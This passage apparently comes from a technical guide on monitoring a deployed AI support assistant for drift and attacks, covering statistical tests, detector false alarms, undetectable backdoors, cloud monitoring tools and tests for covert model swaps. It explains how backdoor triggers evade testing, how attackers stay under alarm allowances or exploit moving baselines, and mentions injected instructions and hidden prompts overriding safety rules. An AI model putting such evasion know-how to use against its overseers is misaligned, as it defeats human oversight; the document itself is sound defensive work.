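1. Compute the difference *S* between the old results and the new ones, by whatever measure.
2. Put all the results in one pool and forget which were old.
3. Deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the difference *S*<sup>(*b*)</sup> between those.
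4. Repeat this *B* times, perhaps 10,000.
5. Work out how often chance alone did at least as well:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \geq S\}$$

The shop's pool holds 800 results, of which 26 are successful attacks. Randomly splitting them into two groups of 400 produces a difference of at least 10 successes about 7% of the time. The shop's result is therefore not significant at the 5% level under the permutation test, although it is under the *z* test. The shop should treat the result as borderline and run more attacks.

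Step 2 is valid only if old and new results would be interchangeable in the absence of a change. They wouldn't be if the load on the provider's servers differed between the two recordings, and the test might then correctly detect a difference unrelated to security.

### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. A team that tests daily should therefore expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is about 50%.

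The 18 is an average over many possible baselines. If the shop compares every day with the same first-day sample, the number of false alarms depends heavily on that sample. If only 3 attacks had succeeded on the first day by luck, while the long-run average was 8 a day, more than one ordinary day in six would have set off the alarm. Recording the baseline over 30 days, or 12,000 attacks, would estimate the attack success rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

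The shop could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by 365, which would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%. But with a baseline of 8 successful attacks, the test would then raise an alarm only if at least 32 attacks succeeded in a day, a rate of 8%.

Sequential tests let the operator look at the results as often as it likes. In one family of them, a bettor starts with £1 and wagers on each new result. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the bettor's expected wealth *W* never rises above £1. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*:

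$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t} W_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \leq \alpha$$

For a 5% false-alarm limit, the operator raises the alarm when the £1 has become £20.

A simple version for the shop treats the baseline rate of 2% as known. A bettor who suspects a rise to 4.5% multiplies the stake by 4.5/2.0 = 2.25 for each successful attack and by 95.5/98.0 ≈ 0.974 for each failed one. If 18 of 400 attacks succeed in a day, £1 becomes about £113 and the alarm goes off. If only 8 succeed, £1 shrinks to about 3p.

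Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a more general version. It sends each prompt to the old model and the new one, and a scoring program gives both answers a number between 0 and 1, for toxicity say. If these scores are *b<sub>t</sub>* and *b′<sub>t</sub>*, wealth changes by

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

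where *φ* is a small neural network that learns from the earlier results how to bet. The tolerance *ε* works as a fee on every bet. With a fee, the bettor can't be expected to profit from a difference smaller than *ε*, so the operator can let small changes pass.

Richter and colleagues tried the test with no tolerance on three open models. They trained away each model's safety behaviour, saving ten altered versions of each. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 answers. For more heavily altered versions, it needed only hundreds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, but with 24 repeats that means at most one false alarm, so the proof supports the false-alarm limit better than the experiment does.

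The method is better suited to a single comparison of two models than to continuous monitoring. In the simple version above, ten quiet days would shrink the £1 so much that reaching £20 would take about nine bad days in a row. The method also needs answers from the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the test. A shop that wants to use the method later should store several thousand answers at the start.

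### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, is designed for permanent watching. It adds up each day's excess over the baseline and never lets the total fall below zero, so quiet days can't build up credit against a later rise. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the day's count, *μ*<sub>0</sub> the baseline average, *k* an allowance and *h* a limit,

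$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h$$

The shop's chart has a baseline of 8 successful attacks a day, an allowance of 3 and a limit of 15. If successes jump to 18 a day, each day adds 18 − 8 − 3 = 7 to the total. The total rises to 7, then 14, then 21, so it passes the limit and raises the alarm on the third day. The shop runs a second chart with the signs reversed to detect falls, such as a drop in the refusal rate.

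Real counts vary from day to day, so the delay does too. The table gives rough average delays from a standard approximation, assuming that attempts are independent and the baseline average is exactly 8.

| True average of successful attacks a day | Average daily push on the total | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no change) | −3 | More than a century |
| 9 | −2 | Several years |
| 10 | −1 | About half a year |
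| 11 | 0 | About a month |
| 14 | +3 | About 6 days |
| 18 | +7 | About 3 days |

The daily *z* test is only slightly faster. When the true average is 18, nearly half of all days come in below 18 and pass, so the test takes about two days to raise the alarm. The chart takes roughly one day longer but avoids nearly all of the shop's false alarms.

Lowering the limit from 15 to 8 would bring the alarm forward to the second day but produce a false alarm every few years. Most organisations would probably accept that trade-off. A lower limit always shortens delays and increases false alarms, and the only way to improve both is to collect more data each day or measure something less noisy.

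### Rises that never set off the alarm

The allowance keeps harmless variation from triggering an alarm, but it can also hide a small rise in successful attacks. If successes went from 8 a day to exactly 10, each day would add 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, and the total would stay at zero. In practice, daily counts vary, and a chance run of high counts would trip the chart after some months, as in the table. Until then, a quarter more attacks would succeed than before. An attacker who knows the allowance can stay within it. Richter and colleagues' tolerance has the same effect.

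A reference that follows recent data is worse, because it can hide a slow rise. Suppose the daily number of successful attacks rises by one each week, and the shop always compares this week with last week. The first comparison is 63 successes against 56, out of 2,800 attempts each, which gives a *z* of only 0.65, and *z* shrinks as the counts grow. A cumulative-sum chart with last week's average as its baseline would also miss the rise, because each week's increase of 1 is less than the allowance of 3. After a year, 60 attacks a day would be succeeding, a rate of 15%, without any alarm. With the original baseline of 8, the chart would raise the alarm in about the fifth week.

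A moving reference is still useful because it adapts to the seasons and finds sudden changes well. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used one to look for abrupt changes in served models, comparing each window of 24 hourly readings with the adjacent window. They name Page's chart as a possible alternative. The shop can run both kinds of comparison, provided it keeps the original baseline.

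### Why most alarms can be false

The alarms discussed so far concern the assistant as a whole. A detector that judges single conversations has a different problem, which Axelsson (1999) analysed for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of sessions that are attacks. Let *d* be the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate on honest sessions. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

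$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The shop's 500 conversations a day add up to 100,000 in 200 days. Suppose 10 of them are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It would then raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to nearly half. The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate because honest sessions far outnumber attacks.

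Axelsson considered a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. He doubted that detectors could reach that rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He says he assumed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to find. The formula holds for any number of intrusions, but the share of false alarms at a given site depends on that number.

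The shop would get about five alarms a day, which one employee could check. But only one in 112 would be real, or about one every three weeks. Axelsson believed that people would learn to ignore alarms that were so rarely real, even if they had time to check them all. He offered this as an opinion and didn't test it, but it seems plausible.

A second check on each alarm can remove most of the false ones. If it also caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a second model that reads the same odd conversation may well make the same ones.

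The same problem affects drift tests. If the assistant changes twice in a year and the daily test gives 18 false alarms, about nine out of ten alarms are false.

### Unusual doesn't mean malicious

The base-rate argument takes the false-alarm rate as given. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that there are deeper reasons why it stays high when a detector learns what is normal and flags the rest. *Mind the Gap* (2020) lists six difficulties that they identified in detecting network intrusions:

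- Machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences.
- Errors are very costly.
- There is a "semantic gap" between a detector's result and what it means to the people who run the network.
- Normal traffic varies enormously.
- Sound evaluation is hard.
- The adversary adapts.

The shop illustrates the semantic gap. A customer who writes in Latvian at four in the morning to return eleven lampshades is very unusual but honest, while a fraudster who claims £40 for a pair of shoes looks like any other customer. A measure of unusualness ranks the honest customer as more suspicious than the fraudster, and a more accurate measure would do so more reliably.

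One reply is that the technology has improved. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) cites newer methods for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the commercial use of machine learning to find defects on car assembly lines, where errors are also expensive. It suggests that such methods may help to find new attacks. This is a fair answer to the claim that machine learning can't find novelty, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of the semantic gap. The new methods also detect only that something is different, and car defects aren't deliberately disguised, as attacks can be.

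*DeepAID* (2021) addresses this gap. It describes security staff "overwhelmed by tons of meaningless false positives" and presents a tool that explains why a detector flagged an event, so that staff can correct the detector. For the shop, "flagged because the refund came before any return" would be far more useful than a score of 0.97. Someone has to read the explanations, and the approach eases the base-rate problem only to the extent that the corrections lower the false-alarm rate.

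The debate is still open. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the criticisms by Sommer and Paxson and by Axelsson as unresolved weaknesses, and uses them to argue for detectors that look up relevant evidence and reason about it. That could narrow the semantic gap, but attackers can then target the material the detector looks up, as the paper's title indicates. Claims of success in this area also deserve some suspicion. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten pitfalls that can bias results and finds them widespread even in papers at top conferences.

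Sommer and Paxson's argument applies most strongly to detectors that learn from open-ended traffic. Much of it does not apply to a fixed test set, because the team knows which requests are attacks and what the right response is. However, a fixed set covers only the attacks somebody thought of.

### Rare triggers

A backdoor exploits exactly this limit. Suppose the trigger occurs in one random prompt in a million. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 random tests is

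$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The shop would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and could easily mistake one strange reply among 3 million for ordinary noise.

One in a million is also a high estimate of the chance that a random prompt contains the trigger. A trigger of four particular words in order, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, would appear by chance about once in 10<sup>16</sup> tries. But the attacker knows the phrase and can use it in every message. A failure rate measured on random prompts therefore doesn't predict the failure rate under attack, however large the sample.

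Searching deliberately for the trigger might do better than random testing. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient search will succeed for some backdoors, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The main example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, in this case a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm builds in a check for a digital signature, the same mechanism developers use to sign model files. If an application contains a valid signature hidden in unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, the classifier reverses its decision. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature.

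The proof covers any classifier. Someone who can query both the clean and backdoored versions, but can't look inside either, can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help in making new ones. The proof assumes the signature scheme is secure, meaning nobody can forge signatures in a practical amount of time.

Under this first result, an expert who reads the model's weights might still find the signature check. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a full view of the weights and training data doesn't help an expert detect the tampering. In these cases, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from.

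| | Any classifier | Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer and random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can see | Answers to queries | Everything, including weights and data | Everything, including weights and data |
| What must be hard to compute | Forging a digital signature | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions | Finding a hidden cluster planted in a random network |

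In every case the proof protects the backdoor only against inspectors with realistic computing power. With unlimited time, one could try all possible inputs.

The proofs concern classifiers, and the stronger ones concern types of classifier far simpler than a language model. They show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but the backdoors attackers actually plant may still be detectable. If an attacker swaps the files after approval, a hash comparison would still reveal the swap. However, the proofs do mean that no amount of behavioural testing can certify that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

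Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look at ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The buyer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them, although this doesn't cover a buyer who also relies on the trainer's expertise. The signature-based backdoors can survive further training by the buyer. Adding random noise to each input can break the hidden signature, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows about the noise can also plan for it.

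The shop has a simpler option because its assistant acts through tools. Abbas and colleagues recommend that support systems separate writing text from the authority to act, so that an assistant may draft the explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. A check against the warehouse records works the same way whether or not the model has a backdoor.

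## How organisations set baselines in practice

Drift statistics are only useful to an organisation that has recorded a baseline and decided how large a departure should raise an alarm. Organisations often seem to have done neither. The evidence comes from NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for 33 staff of US federal agencies, 26 outside specialists, and 157 people from universities, evaluation firms and companies that host or use AI. These figures add up to 216, though the report gives a total of more than 250.

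Two reviewers sorted the remarks into six categories of monitoring: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

People at the workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They also lacked ground truth, a trustworthy record of the right answers, and didn't know how to tell when a model had gone stale. One person found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another complained that monitoring teams ignore the uncertainty in their own measurements.

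Rao and colleagues classify most of these problems as questions of whether a system works as intended. The only barrier they list specifically for security is that a model may behave differently when observed. The workshops therefore provide only indirect evidence about security baselines, although a team with no record of normal refunds can hardly spot abnormal ones.

The evidence is also limited to what people chose to report. Five of the six questions at the two smaller workshops were about gaps, barriers, concerns or open questions, so complaints were bound to dominate. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the quotations are only near-verbatim. Anonymity may have made people more candid, but it also stops anyone from checking their accounts. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the workshops, invited people to the smaller ones for their knowledge of monitoring. Less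 specialised organisations probably have at least as much trouble, but the workshops can't show what share of organisations lacks a baseline.

Estimating that share would take a survey of a representative sample, with carefully worded questions. A firm that only monitors response times could truthfully answer yes to "Do you monitor your AI systems?" It would be better to ask when the firm last compared its model's attack success rate with a recorded value, and what it did about the result.

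### When the measure becomes a target

Workshop participants also named Goodhart's law as a major challenge. The law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This is a serious problem for baselines, though Rao and colleagues give it one sentence and a footnote.

Suppose the shop pays its assistant's developers a bonus for lowering the attack success rate on its fixed set of 400 attacks. The developers could add instructions to the system prompt that block the wording of those attacks. The measured rate would fall from 2% to zero, but a fraudster using new wording would succeed as often as before. The rate had been a reasonable guide to the assistant's resistance, but the bonus would have made it unreliable.

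The shop could keep some attacks hidden from the developers and write new ones every few months. It would still need the old set for comparisons over time, but a growing gap between results on the old and new sets would suggest that the team had been tuning the model to the old attacks. A target for the number of alarms would create a similar problem, because the easiest way to reduce alarms is to raise the threshold.

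The streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get, also came up in the workshops. Response times and error counts are easy to collect, but finding refunds with no matching return requires joining the assistant's logs to the warehouse's records.

### How monitoring tools build a baseline

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google sell tools that automate parts of the work. Their manuals are good evidence of what the tools do, but not of how many customers use them or how many attacks they catch.

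All three tools work in roughly the same way. The customer supplies reference data, often the model's training data. The tool computes the distribution of each column in the reference data and in recent traffic, then measures the distance between the two. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the tool raises an alert.

AWS's *Create a Baseline* describes two files that Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor produces from the training data. One contains statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each numerical column, and the other contains suggested constraints for later data. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* includes each column's data type and completeness, whether negative values may occur, and the default drift thresholds. Later runs report violations, which AWS's *Schema for Violations (constraint_violations.json file)* divides into six kinds.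 Missing columns, extra columns, wrong data types and too many blanks are the four kinds that do not involve distances.

Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends comparing a model's inputs with its training data, and its predictions with validation data, which developers hold back to check the model. But the default set-up in Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* uses recent production data as the reference for everything, so customers have to change the setting to follow the recommendation.

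Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes the older version of its monitoring tool as ready for production and the newer one as a preview. Both can compare current traffic with training data or with earlier traffic. *Set up model monitoring*, the manual for the newer version, warns that small samples make the measured drift volatile and suggests a longer time window to avoid needless alerts.

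| | SageMaker Model Monitor | Azure Machine Learning | Google Model Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Usually training data | Recent production data in the standard set-up | Training data or earlier production data |
| Distance | Largest gap between cumulative distributions, or a chi-squared test for categories | A choice of several, including the population stability index | Largest gap in any category's share, or Jensen-Shannon divergence |
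| Threshold | 0.1 by default | "Smart" defaults, which the customer can change | 0.3 by default in the older version |
| Schedule | Every 1 to 24 hours, or on demand | Daily, weekly or monthly, depending on traffic | On a schedule the customer sets |
| Alert | A list of violations, plus figures for Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service | An email to whoever set up the monitor | An email |

The schedule for SageMaker comes from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor now supports one-time monitoring jobs for quick troubleshooting* (2023). AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *CloudWatch Metrics*, and now recommends open-source replacements that customers run in their own accounts.

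### Default thresholds on the shop's refunds

The default thresholds would be too high for the shop. With a threshold of 0.3 on the largest gap in any category's share, an alert would go out only if refunds rose from 6% of conversations to more than 36%, or from 30 a day to more than 180. Even with a threshold of 0.1, refunds could reach 80 a day without an alert.

Some examples in the manuals instead set the threshold too low. In Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs*, the sample code sets the threshold for categories at 0.001. On a day with 500 conversations, one more refund than average would trigger an alert. One of Microsoft's sample files uses 0.01 for the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. If the shop applied this threshold to its daily shares of look-ups, hand-overs and refunds, chance alone would trigger an alert on more than four days in five.

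The sample values are only placeholders, and Microsoft tells readers to adjust its files to their own needs. But Google's default and its sample value for the same kind of distance differ by a factor of 300, so the shop can't learn its false-alarm rate by copying a number from a manual.

Tracking more columns also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tracks 20 independent columns and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is about 18%. One of the replacements in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* avoids this by sending an alert only when more than 30% of columns have drifted. Six of the shop's 20 columns could then drift without an alert, and a refund fraud might affect only two, the number of refunds and their size. A lighter replacement also sends an alert if there is drift in any column the customer has marked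 as critical. The shop should use that option and mark the refund columns.

### Text and agents

The tools mainly suit tabular models, which take a row of values, such as a customer's age, income and existing debts, and return a prediction. They are less suited to models that take free text, such as customer complaints, because the text isn't arranged in columns. Google Cloud restricts the newer version of its tool to tabular models, Microsoft's built-in drift signals need tabular data, and SageMaker builds its automatic baseline from simple tables.

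Each night, the shop could run a program that turns every conversation into a table row recording the tools the assistant called, the number of steps, the language, the size of any refund, and whether the assistant declined the request or handed it to staff. The same drift calculations would then work on the assistant's actions. But a refund prompted by an injected instruction would look the same in this table as a legitimate one.

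Another column could record whether the goods came back within 21 days. This is ground truth, but it arrives three weeks late. AWS and Microsoft both handle this delay by giving each prediction an identifier, then using it to match the prediction to the outcome. The shop therefore has to log an identifier with every refund from the start, because old records are hard to match without one.

Scoring the text itself is harder. Microsoft's tool can use a GPT model to score answers for groundedness (whether the source material supports them), relevance, fluency, similarity and coherence. This feature is still in preview, and Microsoft advises against relying on previews for production work. It takes no reference data, so it can check a score against a fixed limit but can't compare it with the assistant's past scores. Although the feature has "safety" in its name, none of the five scores measures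 unauthorised actions, so a relevant and fluent explanation of a fraudulent refund could score highly.

One of AWS's replacements tracks scores for safety, relevance and tone to detect declines in quality. This is closer to a behavioural baseline, provided the organisation also records which version of the scoring model produced the scores.

According to Google Cloud, its prebuilt dashboard for generative models covers usage, response times and errors, so it can help detect an outage but is not useful for detecting a persuasive fraudster. On 24 June 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced the general release of security findings and posture summaries on the platform, formerly Vertex AI. Threat monitoring for the software that runs agents and a chart of content violations over time were still in preview. The chart could help the shop see a trend, but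 the trend would depend on what the filter classifies as a violation.

### Fixing the configuration and the reference period

The manuals and the complaints from the workshops together suggest an order for the work, illustrated here with invented figures for the shop. The shop first approves one model version, system prompt, set of tools and refund limit, records them in its posture baseline, and allows no changes to them while it takes measurements. If someone edits the prompt halfway through, the record will combine results from two different assistants and won't accurately describe either. If a change can't wait, the shop has to start the measurements again.

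Next, the shop chooses a reference period. AWS, in *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, advises customers to collect data during normal operation, including busy and quiet hours and seasonal variation. Four full weeks would cover the shop's weekly pattern but not Christmas, so the shop should call its first baseline provisional and expect refunds to differ from it in January.

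Google's tool lets the customer compare the past 24 hours with the same 24 hours a week earlier, so that a Monday is compared with a Monday. This is only a partial solution, because the reference period moves forward every day and the original baseline has to stay fixed. Microsoft's tool lets the customer set fixed start and end dates for the baseline.

The shop cannot use any of the three tools to determine whether an attack was already under way during the reference period. The assistant would issue about 840 refunds over four weeks, few enough for staff to check each one against the warehouse's records. If 12 have no matching return, staff should investigate them and remove any confirmed fraud from the baseline. They should also record what they removed, in case a removal turns out to be a mistake.

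### Measuring the noise

The organisation then repeats its fixed tests without changing anything, to learn how much the results vary on their own. SageMaker has a shortcut for accuracy and similar measures. According to AWS's *Model quality metrics and Amazon CloudWatch monitoring*, it calculates the measure on five random selections of 80% of the data and reports the standard deviation of the five results. This calculation requires at least 200 samples.

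This figure probably understates the noise. If each selection takes no record twice, and *σ* is the standard deviation of single results, the expected spread for an average over *n* records is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{0.8\,n}\,(1-0.8)} = 0.5 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is only half the usual standard error. The five selections overlap so much that they can't differ by very much. They also come from the same period, so they can't show how results vary between a quiet night and a busy afternoon.

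Ten separate runs of the 400 attacks, at different hours over two weeks, would be more informative. Suppose the runs average 8 successes with a standard deviation of 4.5. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 if the attempts were independent and the success rate constant. The extra variation is

$$\sqrt{4.5^2-2.8^2} \approx 3.5$$

successes, and could come from the load on the provider's servers. If the shop ignored it and placed the upper limit two standard deviations above the average, using 2.8, about one ordinary run in ten would cross the limit instead of about one in forty. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the shop should update it as more results come in.

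Ten runs also require 4,000 test conversations. People at the NIST workshops complained about the cost of thorough monitoring, especially for long agent tasks. A refund conversation is short, but an operator whose agent works for an hour on each task may manage only a few dozen repeats. It would then have wider error bars and miss smaller changes.

### Thresholds and the cost of a mistake

With the noise known, the shop can choose a threshold according to what each kind of error costs. If *F* is the number of false alarms a year, *R* the number of real changes a year and *D* the average detection delay in days, then

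$$\text{yearly cost} = c_F F + c_D R D$$

where *c<sub>F</sub>* is the cost of investigating a false alarm and *c<sub>D</sub>* is the loss for each day that a real change goes unnoticed.

The daily *z* test catches a jump to 18 successful attacks a day about one day sooner than the cumulative-sum chart with its limit of 15, but it raises about 18 false alarms a year that the chart avoids. If each false alarm costs £60 in staff time, the test wastes £1,080 a year. With two real changes a year, the test saves two days of losses, so the chart is cheaper if an undetected change costs less than £540 a day. For a shop that could lose £2,000 a day, the test would be cheaper.

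The calculation depends on how well the shop can guess its losses, and that guess may be poor before the first attack. Even so, doing the calculation makes the shop decide what it is protecting. A small change in the assistant's tone can wait for a weekly review, but a rise in refunds without returns needs attention the same day.

The shop can also set two thresholds for the same measure. If the measure crossed the lower one, someone would read a sample of conversations. If it crossed the higher one, staff would have to approve each refund until they found the cause. This would meet the workshops' request for thresholds that lead to a review or a correction.

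### An owner and a plan

Alerts need an owner. Participants at the workshops asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems. They also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" By default, Azure emails the alert to whoever set up the monitor. That person may be a data scientist with no authority over refunds, or may have left the company.

The shop should name one person and a deputy, and give both the authority to lower the refund limit or switch off the refund tool without asking permission. They also need a written plan, starting with the quickest checks:

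1. Compare the settings, prompt and permissions with the posture baseline.
2. Run the fixed tests again.
3. Match recent refunds against the warehouse's records.
4. Ask the provider whether it has changed the model, the filters or the hardware.

The owner can limit the damage before the provider answers. Lowering the automatic refund limit from £200 to £20 for two days would give staff more work and delay some honest customers, but it would cost far less than unchecked fraud.

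### When the baseline may change

The tools differ most in how they replace a baseline. The older version of Google's Model Monitoring recalculates the baseline only if the customer updates the training dataset. Azure's standard set-up moves the baseline forward with recent traffic. Google's tool for monitoring stored model inputs compares each snapshot with the one from the previous run, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor features*, so each snapshot becomes the next baseline even if nobody has reviewed the result.

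For security, the approach of the older Google tool is the best starting point, because the baseline changes only when somebody decides to change it. The shop could allow re-baselining under these conditions:

- The owner has found the cause of the departure and can point to evidence, such as a release note or an entry in the change log.
- Someone other than the person who made the change has approved it.
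- The new configuration has passed the fixed tests, including the attacks.
- The shop has recorded a new reference period and measured the noise again.
- The old baseline remains on file with the date and the reason for replacing it.

Organisations can keep a separate baseline for seasonal changes. If a shop's refunds double after Christmas, it can compare each January with the last. It shouldn't treat January's level as normal for the whole year.

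Old baselines stay useful because small approved changes add up. Suppose five successive updates each raise the attack success rate by half a percentage point. With 400 attacks per test, no single rise would be distinguishable from chance, so each update would pass if the organisation compared it only with the previous version. Together, the updates would raise the rate from 2.0% to 4.5%. An absolute ceiling of, say, 3% would stop this whatever the previous baseline was.

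Sometimes the shop can't refuse a change, because the provider withdraws the old model on a fixed date. The shop can then apply the same restrictions it used on the assistant's first day, with a low refund limit and more checks by staff, until the new model's baseline is complete.

Automatic retraining bypasses all of these conditions. Microsoft describes how a fall in a model's accuracy can start retraining without anyone's involvement. That may be sensible when customers' habits have changed, but if an attacker caused the fall, the new model might learn from data the attacker influenced, and its behaviour would then become the next baseline. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the measurement of drift, but they don't give an answer. The shop can at least require a person to approve the automatically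 retrained model before it replaces the old one.

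## Testing whether the served model has changed

The shop's rules for re-baselining depend on it knowing when the provider has changed the model, but the provider may not tell it. A provider can compress the model to save money, train it further, add hidden instructions or move it to other machines while the endpoint keeps reporting the same name. The shop has no weights to hash, so it has to judge from the model's answers whether the model has changed.

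If the shop only wants to know whether the endpoint's behaviour has changed since the baseline, it can compare new answers with the ones it stored then. This comparison would not reveal a provider that had served a cheaper model from the first day. Checking that the endpoint serves the advertised model is harder, because the shop needs a trustworthy copy of that model to compare it with. Such copies exist for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but not for most commercial ones.

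Either comparison is a two-sample test. Researchers have proposed several such tests since 2024, which differ mainly in whether they take the full text, a simple count, a rank or a probability from each answer.

### Comparing texts

Model Equality Testing uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare full texts. Gao and colleagues got their median power of 77.4% by asking models to continue Wikipedia passages in five languages, with about ten answers per prompt. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model (one of Meta's open-weight models) on 1,000 examples. The test detected the change more than half the time after the model had been trained on each example once, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. The shop's test requests therefore don't have to cover the subject of the retraining.

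Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. The test distinguished nearly all pairs among 13 models every time. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, which it told apart about 75% of the time.

A cruder approach reduces each text to one number, such as its word count, and compares the two sets of numbers with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If *F*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) is the share of old texts with at most *x* words, and *F*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) is the same share for new texts, the test uses the largest gap between the two curves:

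$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tested whether model changes could be detected in reviews, news stories and tweets generated by five older OpenAI models. Word count worked about as well as much more elaborate measures of style. They also mixed texts from two models to imitate an update during sampling. With 11,000 texts on each side of the comparison, word count detected a 3% difference in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a 2% difference.

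Small differences are hard to detect even in large samples. With 22,000 texts on each side, *D* must reach about 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. Replacing 1% of the texts can shift a curve by at most 0.01, so no feature of the text could reliably reveal the change. The shop would need 44 days of conversations to collect 22,000 texts.

The test can detect a hidden instruction with fewer texts. Dima and colleagues told a Llama model to write book reviews. They then added a line calling it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and told it to ignore that line. The reviews looked normal, but across 3,000 of them the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Calling the model the brightest and happiest also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test can reveal that someone has added an instruction, but the direction of the change doesn't reliably indicate what the instruction was.

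### Ranking an answer against a local copy

A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts, especially if the customer repeats them, and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each prompt once and uses ordinary questions from real users. The auditor needs its own copy of the model, so the method works only for open-weight models.

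For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. It scores every answer by how unusual its tokens are. At each position, the local model orders its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the places that the answer's tokens occupy in that order. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of the endpoint's answer to prompt *i*, and *s<sub>ij</sub>* are the scores of the *m* local answers, the rank of the endpoint's answer is

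$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left( \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s_{ij} = s_i\} \right)$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer more unusual than 63 of the 100 local answers has a rank of 0.63. If the endpoint serves the same model, its ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it serves a different model, they will usually bunch up somewhere. The Cramér-von Mises test measures the bunching by putting the *n* ranks in order and comparing them with evenly spaced values:

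$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left( r_{(k)} - \frac{k-\tfrac{1}{2}}{n} \right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that could not detect substitution would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. For three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the rank test scored 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, while the maximum mean discrepancy test scored 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. The rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

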